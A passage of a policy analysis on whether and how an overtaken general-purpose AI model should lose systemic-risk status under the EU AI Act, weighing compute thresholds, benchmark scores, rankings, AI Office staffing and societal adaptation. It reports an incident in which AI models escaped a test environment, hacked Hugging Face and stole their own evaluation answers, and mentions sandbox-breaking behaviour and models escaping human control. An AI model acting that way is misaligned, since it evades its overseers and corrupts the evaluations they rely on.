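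Lawmakers also made an explicit exception for older technology elsewhere in the Act. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that includes systems used in employment and policing, generally apply to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly. Providers of general-purpose models already on the market only got extra time to comply. This suggests that lawmakers did not see age as a reason to exempt general-purpose models, though the evidence is indirect because a model can predate the rules without having been overtaken.

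A developer that relied on automatic lapse would be taking a considerable risk, because the Commission could disagree and fine it. The developer could argue in court that Model A no longer had high-impact capabilities at the time of the alleged breach, and it might win. But few companies would risk a fine to save the cost of testing an old model.

Asking the European Commission for a decision is safer, and the Commission has left some room to do so. It says that when it accepts or rejects a developer's arguments, it may consider uncertainties in the information and set conditions for "potential future reassessment". For example, it could reject a developer's arguments but agree to reassess the model once five other companies had released better ones. The Commission connects this flexibility with proportionality and the developer's right to good administration, and both seem to apply equally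 to a model that rivals have overtaken.

However, the passage is about developers that have contested the presumption. Model A's developer didn't, so there is no decision in which the Commission could have set conditions for it. Other developers may therefore decide to contest the presumption even with little hope of winning, to get a decision in which the Commission says when they can ask again. That would add to the work of the Commission's small evaluation unit.

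It would also be fairer to let the Commission reconsider. After it accepts a developer's arguments, a substantial change in the facts can bring the model back into the class, so it would be odd if such a change could never take a model out. A designated model with the same abilities as Model A would also be eligible for reassessment after six months. There may be some reason to treat presumed models more strictly, since they exceeded a clear threshold and their developers had a chance to object. But Model A's developer had that chance before the model existed, and could not have known then which rivals would overtake it.

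A new notification has less support in the text. Article 52(1) requires one when a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or when it becomes known that it will. Model A's developer learned this in September 2025, and a rival's release does not make Model A meet the condition again. The duty to notify again after a successful rebuttal shows that the Commission can receive more than one notification for the same model, but that duty exists to bring models back into the class. If developers of presumed models could notify again whenever they liked, they would also be better off than developers of designated models, who must wait six months between attempts.

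On the most defensible reading, Model A keeps the status until the Commission decides otherwise. The Commission can probably make that decision at the developer's request, but no provision clearly obliges it to. The developer would probably raise the matter informally first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's first tool of choice for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. If the talks failed, a formal refusal would give the developer a decision to challenge in court.

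### The list of models with the status

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and intellectual property. This duty supports the view that the status ends by a Commission decision. If the status lapsed automatically, the list could become wrong whenever a rival released a better model, and the Commission might not notice. A developer could also use the duty to argue that a list is out of date if it includes a model that no longer qualifies.

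The European Commission's pages show no sign that the list exists yet. Its page on Article 52, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, links to the guidelines but not to a list. Its page on enforcement powers describes information from developers and dialogues with them but does not mention a list. Neither these pages nor its guidance on classification names any model that the Commission has designated, or released from the status after a rebuttal or reassessment.

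The Commission may have made such decisions privately. Its guidelines entitle the developer to a reasoned decision on its arguments but do not provide for publishing the decision. Without the list, a business whose products are built on an older model has no official way to check whether the extra duties still apply to that model.

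## How to tell that a model has fallen behind

A developer that wants the Commission to remove an old model's systemic-risk status has to show how far behind the model is. The developer could compare the model's training compute with that of the largest run so far, compare scores on capability tests, or count how many models rank higher. The result depends on the measure, because a model can be far behind on one and almost level on another.

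### Distance from the largest training run

A relative threshold can move with the size of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning (2025) call this a "frontier-connected" threshold in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. In their example, a regulator notes the largest model that exists at the start of a three-month period. Any model trained during that period then gets extra duties if it used at least a tenth as much compute, a margin of one order of magnitude. With a margin of half an order of magnitude, the cutoff would be about a third of the largest model's compute, and with one and a half orders, about a thirtieth.

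This example covers only which new models enter the class. To remove Model A, the regulator would have to decide separately to reapply the threshold to models already on the market.

Kumar and Manning estimated how many models each kind of threshold would cover. They started with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is an average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with the lower one weighted three times as heavily. They assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023 in a database kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. In 2023, for instance, models within one order of magnitude of the largest accounted for about 90% of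 training compute. Finally, they filled each size class with randomly drawn models until its compute ran out, and ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Models counted | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of the year | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
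| Models released that year within one order of magnitude of the largest run | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The median for the relative threshold, set at one order of magnitude below the largest run, stays between 14 and 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. It is 6 to 8 for a band of half an order of magnitude, and 20 to 24 for one and a half orders. The contrast with the absolute thresholds is smaller than it looks in the table, because the first two rows are cumulative totals and the last row covers only one year's releases. Going by the medians, about 48 new models would pass 10^25 FLOP during 2028, roughly three times as many as would come within one order of magnitude of the largest run.

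The stability also comes partly from the method. Kumar and Manning divide compute among models according to their size relative to the largest run and carry the past pattern forward, which is close to assuming a steady number of models near the top. When they fixed the largest run for 2024 at the 3.8×10^25 FLOP estimated for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the median count jumped to 31. A relative threshold covers more models when the leader slows down and others catch up. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 fell within their intervals, but the intervals were wide and they had fitted the simulation to data from those years. In 2021, 19 models came within one order of magnitude of the largest run, compared with a simulated median of 9.

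Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar totals starting from investment in the largest training run. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. But its scenarios for the number of models near the largest run in 2030 ranged from 3 to 56, so a regulator that adopted a relative threshold could not plan its staffing around 15 models a year.

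Even the current number of models above 10^25 FLOP is uncertain. Epoch AI lists 33, the newest from mid-2025, and another 22 that are probably below the threshold. The 33 fit Kumar and Manning's median, which rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later. For late 2026, 33 is a minimum. Many developers don't disclose their compute, so Epoch AI infers some of it from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gave projections for August 2025 to August 2026 that ranged from 25 models to 2,007.

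Training runs that reach the EU's compute threshold have become routine for the richest companies. GPT-4 took about twice that much compute. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre of late 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size every month.

### How long Model A would stay within the band

Suppose the regulator does apply a relative threshold to old models. If the largest run grows g-fold a year, then t years after Model A's release it is g^t times the size of Model A's. Model A leaves a band of k orders of magnitude when that ratio reaches 10^k, which gives

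t = k / log10(g).

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

| Yearly growth of the largest run | Half an order of magnitude | One order | One and a half orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 10 months | 20 months | 30 months |
| Fivefold | 9 months | 17 months | 26 months |
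| Sixfold | 8 months | 15 months | 23 months |

If Model A is released on 1 March 2026 and the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, the model would fall outside a band of one order of magnitude in about August 2027, when the largest run would pass 4×10^26 FLOP. The regulator's choice of band affects this date more than the uncertainty about growth does.

A model that starts behind the leader loses systemic-risk status sooner. A model trained with half as much compute as the largest run is already 0.3 orders of magnitude behind at release. If the largest run's compute grows fivefold a year, the model loses its status after one year, when the gap reaches a full order of magnitude.

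The largest run grows in jumps, whereas the formula assumes smooth growth. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the largest model of 2023, at an estimated 5×10^25 FLOP. Fourteen months after Google announced it, xAI released Grok-3, which used about 9.2 times as much compute. Grok 4 followed five months later with about ten times Gemini's compute. If Gemini left the band then, after 19 months, that would agree well with the formula. But these estimates can easily be off by a factor of two, so Gemini may have left when Grok-3 was released, or it may still be inside, because Epoch AI knows of no run larger than Grok 4's.

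Growth could also slow. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Developers would reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, and Model A would stay within one order of magnitude for about 22 months. Developers could avoid the slowdown by using more chips.

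### Why better algorithms pull a compute threshold both ways

As algorithms improve, a regulator has to lower a compute threshold to keep covering models of a given capability. Heim and Koessler point out that this progress is also a reason to raise the threshold, because startups and academics become able to develop such models and would then have duties they can't easily afford. The regulator would also have many more models to oversee. Raising the threshold eases both burdens but leaves some equally capable models uncovered.

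Suppose, as before, that training methods become three times as efficient each year. Two years after Model A's release, another company can match it with about 4.4×10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold. To cover this new model, the Commission would have to lower the threshold below that figure. The lower threshold would also cover models that were trained with 5×10^24 FLOP using the methods of Model A's time and were never close to the frontier. Erben and colleagues warn that a lower threshold could bring in many such "legacy systems", and that the rule might then need an extra condition on when a developer built the model.

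Even a regulator that cares only about risk has limited reason to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall. The threshold could stay where it is, or even rise, if society learns to cope with a capability or if defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

Much of the dilemma comes from using one compute threshold for two purposes. A threshold for identifying frontier models should rise with the largest training run, while a threshold for identifying a fixed level of capability should fall as algorithms improve. The Commission interprets Article 3(64) as targeting the frontier. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute only for that purpose, to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP and to rely mainly on other rules when capabilities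 spread to smaller models. This approach is coherent, but a compute threshold used this way can't establish whether Model A is still dangerous, only whether developers now train on a much larger scale.

A regulator could try to combine the two trends by measuring effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for the efficiency of training methods. If each year the largest run uses five times as much compute and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year. Model A would then leave a band of one order of magnitude after about 10 months, instead of 17 months when measured by raw compute. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

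### One score from many benchmarks

A regulator could instead test what the models can do. In another study for the Joint Research Centre, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose combining the results of several benchmarks into a single score.

The proposed method starts with a table of models and their benchmark results. The worked example has 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge; GPQA-diamond, whose science questions can each take an expert more than half an hour; the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH; and HumanEval, which tests short programming tasks. For actual use, the method would add parts of two benchmarks that test models as agents on software and machine learning tasks.

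A model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the others, so the four columns of the table largely repeat each other. Principal components analysis is a statistical method for condensing such a table. Hobbhahn and colleagues put the benchmarks on a common scale, by subtracting the average result on each one and dividing by its spread. The analysis then finds the weighted sum of the four results that preserves as much as possible of the difference between models. This sum, the first principal component, accounts for 69% of the variation in their data, and they interpret it as general capability. For results written as fractions between 0 and 1, it comes to

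score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

The last number only shifts the scale so that the average model scores zero. On the common scale, each of the four benchmarks has between 23% and 26% of the weight, so a plain average would rank the models in much the same order.

The scores only rank the models, so the regulator then has to choose a model it considers borderline and use that model's score as the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrated this with GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached that cut-off. They note that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice.

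To save money, developers would not have to run every test. In the illustrative version, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro counts as having fallen behind without further testing, and the expensive agent tests come last.

Every six months, the regulator would reset the cut-off to a point between the weakest model that still counts as one of the "most advanced" and the strongest that doesn't. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect some models to fall below the new cut-off and so no longer have high-impact capabilities in the legal sense. Their proposal therefore covers exit as well as entry, unlike Kumar and Manning's example. They leave aside whether the Commission should use the method to decide which models have systemic-risk status.

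Their table also shows that training compute is only a loose guide to capability. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52, well below the cut-off, though Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, almost as much as Model A's. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released about two months later, scored 1.11 with 7.9×10^24 FLOP. Of the two, only the Llama model meets the EU's compute threshold, but only the Qwen model would have high-impact capabilities if GPT-4o were the cut-off.

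### What a capability score can miss

Small differences matter near a cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and would have matched it with 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-diamond. Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors to the benchmark results and found that the ranking barely changed, which supports the method as a whole. This gives less assurance to a developer whose model is close to the cut-off, because two neighbouring models can swap places while the rest of the ranking stays the same.

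How a tester runs a model can matter even more. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it repeatedly hit its length limit before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues present their data as a proof of concept and say that real use would require much more rigour.

Benchmarks also saturate, which means the best models get nearly everything right. Under the formula above, a perfect model would score 4.90, and OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 3.11 in early 2025. As newer models approach the maximum score, an overtaken model looks closer to the frontier than it is. Hobbhahn and colleagues would therefore replace a benchmark once the top three models are within one percentage point of its maximum. But new benchmarks need new weights and a new cut-off, and someone has to run them on Model A too.

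Epoch AI has a similar composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on a larger collection of benchmarks. Its highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, Model A would stay in the class for about a year if a regulator released models from it once they were 14 points behind. In November 2026 the index's statistical method changed, which gives it better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Those estimates would help a regulator that wanted to be, say, 95% confident that Model A was far enough behind before releasing it from the class.

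More seriously, a model can lag overall and still lead in one dangerous field. The general score leaves out 31% of the variation between models in Hobbhahn and colleagues' data. GPT-4o mini, for example, fell below the cut-off even though it beat GPT-4o on the science and mathematics questions. None of the four benchmarks directly measures skill at cyberattacks or designing pathogens, so a model could lose its systemic-risk status because of its low general score while still being the best available tool for one of them.

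Separate scores for each field would help. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026. A regulator could require Model A to be a certain number of months behind in every field the regulator is concerned about. This would be a better condition for release than a low general score, though testing would cost more and good benchmarks don't exist for every danger.

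Developers might also make a model score badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discourage this, because customers would think a model with a low score was poor. That deterrent is weak for Model A, whose developer probably has a newer product to advertise and would save money if the old one did badly. The regulator would need to repeat some of the tests itself. If it got substantially better performance with the same methods, it would need to use its own result, as Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend. It would also have to test the model with current tools, since these can improve an old model's performance after release.

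### Position in a ranking

A regulator could avoid choosing a distance and simply cover the top ten models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines frontier models in roughly this way, as those in the top ten by training compute when they came out. An earlier version of Epoch AI's definition used the top five. Either number is defensible, and neither has a particular connection to risk. Epoch AI also fixes the label at release, so a regulator that wanted old models to leave would have to keep recalculating the ranking. (Banking regulators use another relative measure, scoring each large bank by its share of an industry total.)

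How long a model stays in a top ten depends on how quickly larger models appear. If 15 models a year come within one order of magnitude of the largest run, as in Kumar and Manning's forecast, and all of them are larger than Model A, it drops out after eight months. If only half of them are larger, it stays for 16 months.

Rank also doesn't show how far a model is behind the leader. The eleventh-best model might be almost as good as the first when ten companies release similar models in the same season, or far behind when one company makes a breakthrough. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as a separate model. If every variant counted, a company could push its own older model out of the top ten by releasing several versions of a new one. Epoch AI doesn't count variants of the same base model separately in its count of models above 10^25 FLOP, and a regulator that used rankings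 would need a similar rule.

### Models that outsiders cannot see

All relative measures require the regulator to know where the frontier is, but companies don't reveal everything they have trained. The largest publicly known training run, Grok 4's, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic's Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP, based on how many chips the leading companies had in late 2025 and three months of training.

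That difference is enough to change a model's status. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which took an estimated 6.4×10^25 FLOP to train, is within one order of magnitude of Grok 4 but not of a run of 10^27 FLOP. Not knowing the true frontier therefore tends to keep old models in the class for longer. This error is the safer one if old models are still dangerous, but it wastes money if they aren't.

The Commission can see more than the public because developers must notify it about large training runs and the AI Act may cover even unreleased models, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. But if the Commission relied on this information to remove Model A's systemic-risk status, it might not be able to publish it, and rivals or civil-society groups would find it hard to check the decision.

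Erben and colleagues also worry that leading companies could disclose information strategically to influence a threshold tied to the largest training run. A company could announce an enormous new run to get its older models out of the class, or say nothing about one to keep its rivals' models in. They suggest that the long-term trend in frontier compute would be a more reliable basis than a single run. Model A's developer could then calculate the exit date in advance, and no single announcement would change it. But if actual growth fell behind the trend, Model A would leave the class on schedule while it was still close to the frontier.

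## The case for releasing models that have been overtaken

The Commission needs a reason to end a provider's duties beyond the fact that newer models have overtaken its model. The argument for ending them has five premises. Three are about risk: the status is a precaution against unknown dangers, those dangers lie mostly in the newest models, and society adapts to what older ones can do. The other two are about the burden on supervisors and companies.

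### Premise 1: The status exists to catch risks that nobody yet understands

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators put duties on the largest models because those models might be dangerous, not because anyone is sure they are. In their view, a compute threshold is only a first filter, and test results should then determine which precautions stay. They think companies should be able to drop any that prove unnecessary, and they expect a precautionary threshold to rise as people learn which models are risky.

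The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, applies the precautionary principle especially to systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the available data. If that is the purpose of the status, Model A had its duties because too little was known about its risks in March 2026, and those duties should ease as more becomes known.

But the class also covers known dangers. Commission guidance lists four: biological attacks, loss of control of a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Some of the duties also have little to do with finding new dangers. Securing Model A's weights keeps thieves from getting a possibly dangerous model, and this is as useful in the model's third year as in its first.

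A supporter of release can reply that knowing the type of danger is different from knowing its size. In 2026 people knew that a model might help with a cyberattack, but not how much Model A would help until testers had tried it. That is right, but testing can also show that a model is dangerous. If two years of evaluations show that Model A gives a novice real help in attacking a power grid, a stronger reason for its status replaces the precautionary one. The premise therefore supports release only for models with reassuring results, and somebody has to check the results to identify those models.

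### Premise 2: The unknowns are at the frontier, and an old model has a track record

Heim and Koessler sort models into those above, at and below the current frontier. Models above it matter most to them because the abilities of such models may be unprecedented and hard to predict. Some uncertainty remains about models below the frontier. Covering them gives a margin of safety but is also the choice most likely to burden companies whose models turn out to be harmless.

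An incident in July 2026 fits this argument. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had escaped a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to their own evaluation. The Next Web describes this as the first documented case of its kind. The incident shows that new models can do things their developers did not expect, but it doesn't rule out the same in older models, because companies run their most demanding tests on the newest ones. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use only internally. If so, supervisors should be looking at models even further ahead of Model A.

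The track record is the weaker half of the premise, because some harms take years to appear and investigators may never connect them to a model. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that AI's role in a harm is often far more indirect and diffuse than the role of cigarettes in lung disease. Companies that sign the Code of Practice acknowledge that information about a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before they learn of the incident.

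When investigators fail to trace some incidents to a model, the absence of traced incidents is weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose Model A is equally likely to be harmless or to contribute to one serious incident every two years on average, and investigators trace only one in five such incidents to the model. A dangerous Model A would have a probability of e^(−0.2), or about 82%, of going two years without a traced incident. Two such years would therefore lower the probability that it is dangerous only from 50% to 45%. If investigators traced every incident, the probability would fall to 27%.

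The value of a clean record as evidence depends on how well people report and investigate incidents. That evidence gets worse once a model loses systemic-risk status, because its developer no longer has to report incidents.

An old model can also become more capable. According to Heim and Koessler, techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. For Model A, that would be equivalent to training with 2×10^26 to 8×10^26 FLOP. They don't expect this to change the ranking much, because new techniques help newer models too, and some work better on larger ones. That is a good answer if systemic-risk status depends on a model's rank, but not if it depends on what people can do with Model A.

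Developers will probably try a new technique on their newest models first, so evaluators would see the danger there and could then re-examine Model A. This only works if someone does re-examine it and the developer has kept enough of its testing records and staff to help.

### Premise 3: Time spent on old models is time taken from new ones

Only the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so it can't pass old models to national regulators. In July 2026 its unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people. Earlier that year Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a slightly higher figure for the AI safety unit of over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

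Epoch AI counts at least 33 models above the compute threshold, which is about one evaluator per model. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models at the end of 2026, which would mean one evaluator for every two models.

The Commission expects to add staff, but more slowly than the number of models is forecast to grow. The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people between them, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). That would be an increase of a little over half, while the median forecast has the number of models more than doubling between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. If models instead lost systemic-risk status once they were an order of magnitude behind the largest training run, about 20 would have it at a time, assuming 15 new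 models a year near the frontier, each keeping the status for at most 17 months.

Outside experts consider the planned staff numbers too low. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks. In October, Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the complaints had continued after enforcement began.

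Hiring, as well as money, may limit the EU AI Office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office, which then had just over 125 staff, still lacked a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed an adviser.

The office also has much to do besides evaluating models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received requests. Many of the questions were about copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de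 sécurité* (2026). Staff must read the answers and the submissions that come through new channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

This shows that the office is short of staff, but not that old models take up most of their time. An old model that its developer has already assessed may need very little attention. The Code doesn't require companies to repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and it allows lighter, often automated tests between full assessments. Supervisors can also look at new models first, as the Code's drafters urged, without releasing any old ones.

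Supporters of release reply that duties nobody checks are unfair as well as wasteful, because careful developers keep paying for tests while careless ones save the money and run little risk of being caught. This argument has some merit, but it applies to most laws, since few regulators inspect everyone. An unsupervised duty can still be useful after an accident, when the office can demand the records the developer should have kept. A shortage of staff is a strong reason to give old models less attention, but a weaker reason to end their developers' duties.

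### Premise 4: Society adapts to a given capability

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain from an AI capability to its effects. A company develops the capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Testing and securing a model affect the first two steps. Adaptation means reducing the damage at the later steps, given that the capability exists and has spread.

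They distinguish three kinds of adaptation, none of which depends on who developed the model. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier, defence reduces the chance that it succeeds, and remedy limits the damage if it does. If terrorists might use Model A to attack a power grid, for instance, police can get better at detecting and prosecuting intruders. Software companies can use AI to find and repair the flaws an attacker would exploit. Hospitals can install backup power, and grid operators can practise restarting the network.

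The argument for release is that these measures can replace control of the model, which gets harder over time. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, whose training cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a rule tied to a fixed level of capability would cover more and more small developers, and perhaps eventually individuals. They consider this impractical and undesirable. They think rules based on relative performance may stay feasible for longer if adaptation accompanies them.

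The AI policy researcher Helen Toner develops this into a strategy in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). "Adaptation buffer" is her term for the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments can lengthen this buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier or by slowing their spread for a limited time, but Toner thinks trying to prevent the spread indefinitely would be ineffective and damage freedom.

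She compares it to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) also draws on the nuclear case. Controlling nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international agency and decades of diplomacy. It worked to some extent because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck.

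Article 55 requires Model A's developer to test its own product, which is far milder than watching everybody's computers. So the nuclear comparison is a better argument that such duties can't contain a capability forever than that they are too burdensome.

It is harder to say whether society will use the time. For cyber defence, the buffer may be only six to seven months, the lag that Epoch AI found between the best closed models and the best open-weight one. In the summer of 2026, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The EU waited three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). If the open-weight lag is typical, that wait used up nearly half the buffer.

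The break-in at Hugging Face is further evidence that defences were not ready for the newest models, but it can't show how well they will do against those same models in two years, after companies have had time to repair the flaws. In principle, defenders should have an advantage, because they can use newer models against attackers who have only older ones. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that this could help defenders in cybersecurity if frontier models find and fix flaws faster than widely available models can exploit them. But flaws still have to be repaired after they are found, and the operators of old industrial systems may take years to install an update.

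Law has been slow too. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make fake nude pictures of people without their consent applies only from 2 December 2026, though researchers had documented the problem by 2023. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they were widely understood, and warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond.

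Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short, that the necessary changes may be too hard, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking. Her argument is about misuse by people, and she is less hopeful that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold below the frontier could be justified if society fails to keep pace with rising capabilities, which would favour retention in those cases.

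Adaptation therefore supports release when there is evidence that specific defences now exist. A model's age is a poor substitute for that evidence. Two years may be enough for email providers to learn to filter a new kind of fraud, but far too little for a country to rebuild its water systems.

### Premise 5: Duties without an end burden small developers and those who build on old models

A model's compliance costs don't fall in proportion to its revenue. If testing, securing and reporting on Model A costs €1 million a year, that is 1% of revenue when the model earns €100 million a year, but 20% when it earns €5 million. A share that large may lead the developer to withdraw the model, which would hurt the customers who still use it.

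The €1 million figure is an illustration, because the real cost depends on how much new testing an old model needs. Companies that sign the Code of Practice accept that assessing and reducing systemic risks deserves "significant investment of time and resources". Dealing with the regulator also takes time. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before EU authorities, writes that the AI Office's "Simple request for information" was not as simple as its title suggests.

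But a company that can train a model like Model A is rarely small. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million at mid-2024 prices, excluding staff and earlier experiments. At that rate, Model A would have cost about $28 million. Many of the first models to be overtaken also belong to companies such as OpenAI and Google, which already employ safety teams for their newer products and can run the same tests on old models.

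This objection gets weaker with time. The amount of computing a dollar buys has been doubling about every 2.1 years. If that continues, a run of Model A's size will cost about $7 million by late 2028, which many start-ups could afford. But their models would be new, so letting old models leave the class would do little for them at first. A higher threshold or special treatment for small companies would help them more directly. The Code already allows simpler ways to comply, including possible exemptions from some reporting.

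The case for releasing an overtaken model is most convincing for a small developer that has no newer model to spread the costs across. It is less convincing for businesses that depend on the model. They would suffer if it disappeared, but they also benefit if its developer keeps looking for dangerous flaws.

### Automatic release or a review

A rule that releases every model after a set time, or at a set distance from the frontier, needs reasons that apply to every model it releases. Limited staff is such a reason, because it doesn't depend on what any particular model can do. The argument from novelty also qualifies if lawmakers created the class only to follow the frontier, since a model that is clearly behind would then no longer belong in it. Test results, incident records, defences and the developer's finances vary from case to case, so they support only a review that checks them for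 each model.

The case for automatic release depends largely on how much work a review takes. If 40 old models came up for review each year and each took one evaluator a month, the reviews would require 3.3 years of work, or about 9% of the annual working time of a staff of 36. That seems worthwhile to find the few models that are still dangerous. If each review took three months, the share would be 28%, and automatic release would look much better.

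The Commission could still restore a dangerous model's systemic-risk status by designating it, but it would have to notice the danger without the developer's tests and incident reports. Supporters of automatic release therefore have good reason to want the reporting duty to continue after the other duties end.

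## The case that absolute capability, not rank, determines harm

People who want overtaken models to keep the status argue that the harm people can do with a model depends on what it enables, who can use it and what defences exist. A rival's release changes none of these directly, so they conclude that a fall in rank alone doesn't justify ending a developer's duties.

Suppose attackers use Model A for 10,000 attempted intrusions a year and, as in the earlier example, four in 1,000 succeed, which makes 40 successful intrusions. When another company releases a better model, the expected number of successful intrusions using Model A is still 40, because Model A gives the same help, the same people can use it, and their targets have the same flaws as the day before.

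Risk also depends on who can use a model and how they can use it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everybody, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The two therefore pose different risks, even though they share a rank and an underlying capability.

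The word "directly" also matters, because a rival's release can have indirect effects. Attackers may switch to the better model, which reduces the harm done with Model A without making anyone safer. Defenders may also switch, which is a more serious challenge to the argument.

### Whether better models strengthen defences

The best evidence that newer models make an older one less dangerous comes from software. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports how Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, describes a year of hardening the company's Firefox browser with successive Claude models. Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, even though each round had left fewer and subtler bugs. An attacker who has only the older model is now mostly searching for flaws that Mozilla has had the chance to find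 and fix. The older model hasn't changed, but newer models have probably made it less dangerous to Firefox.

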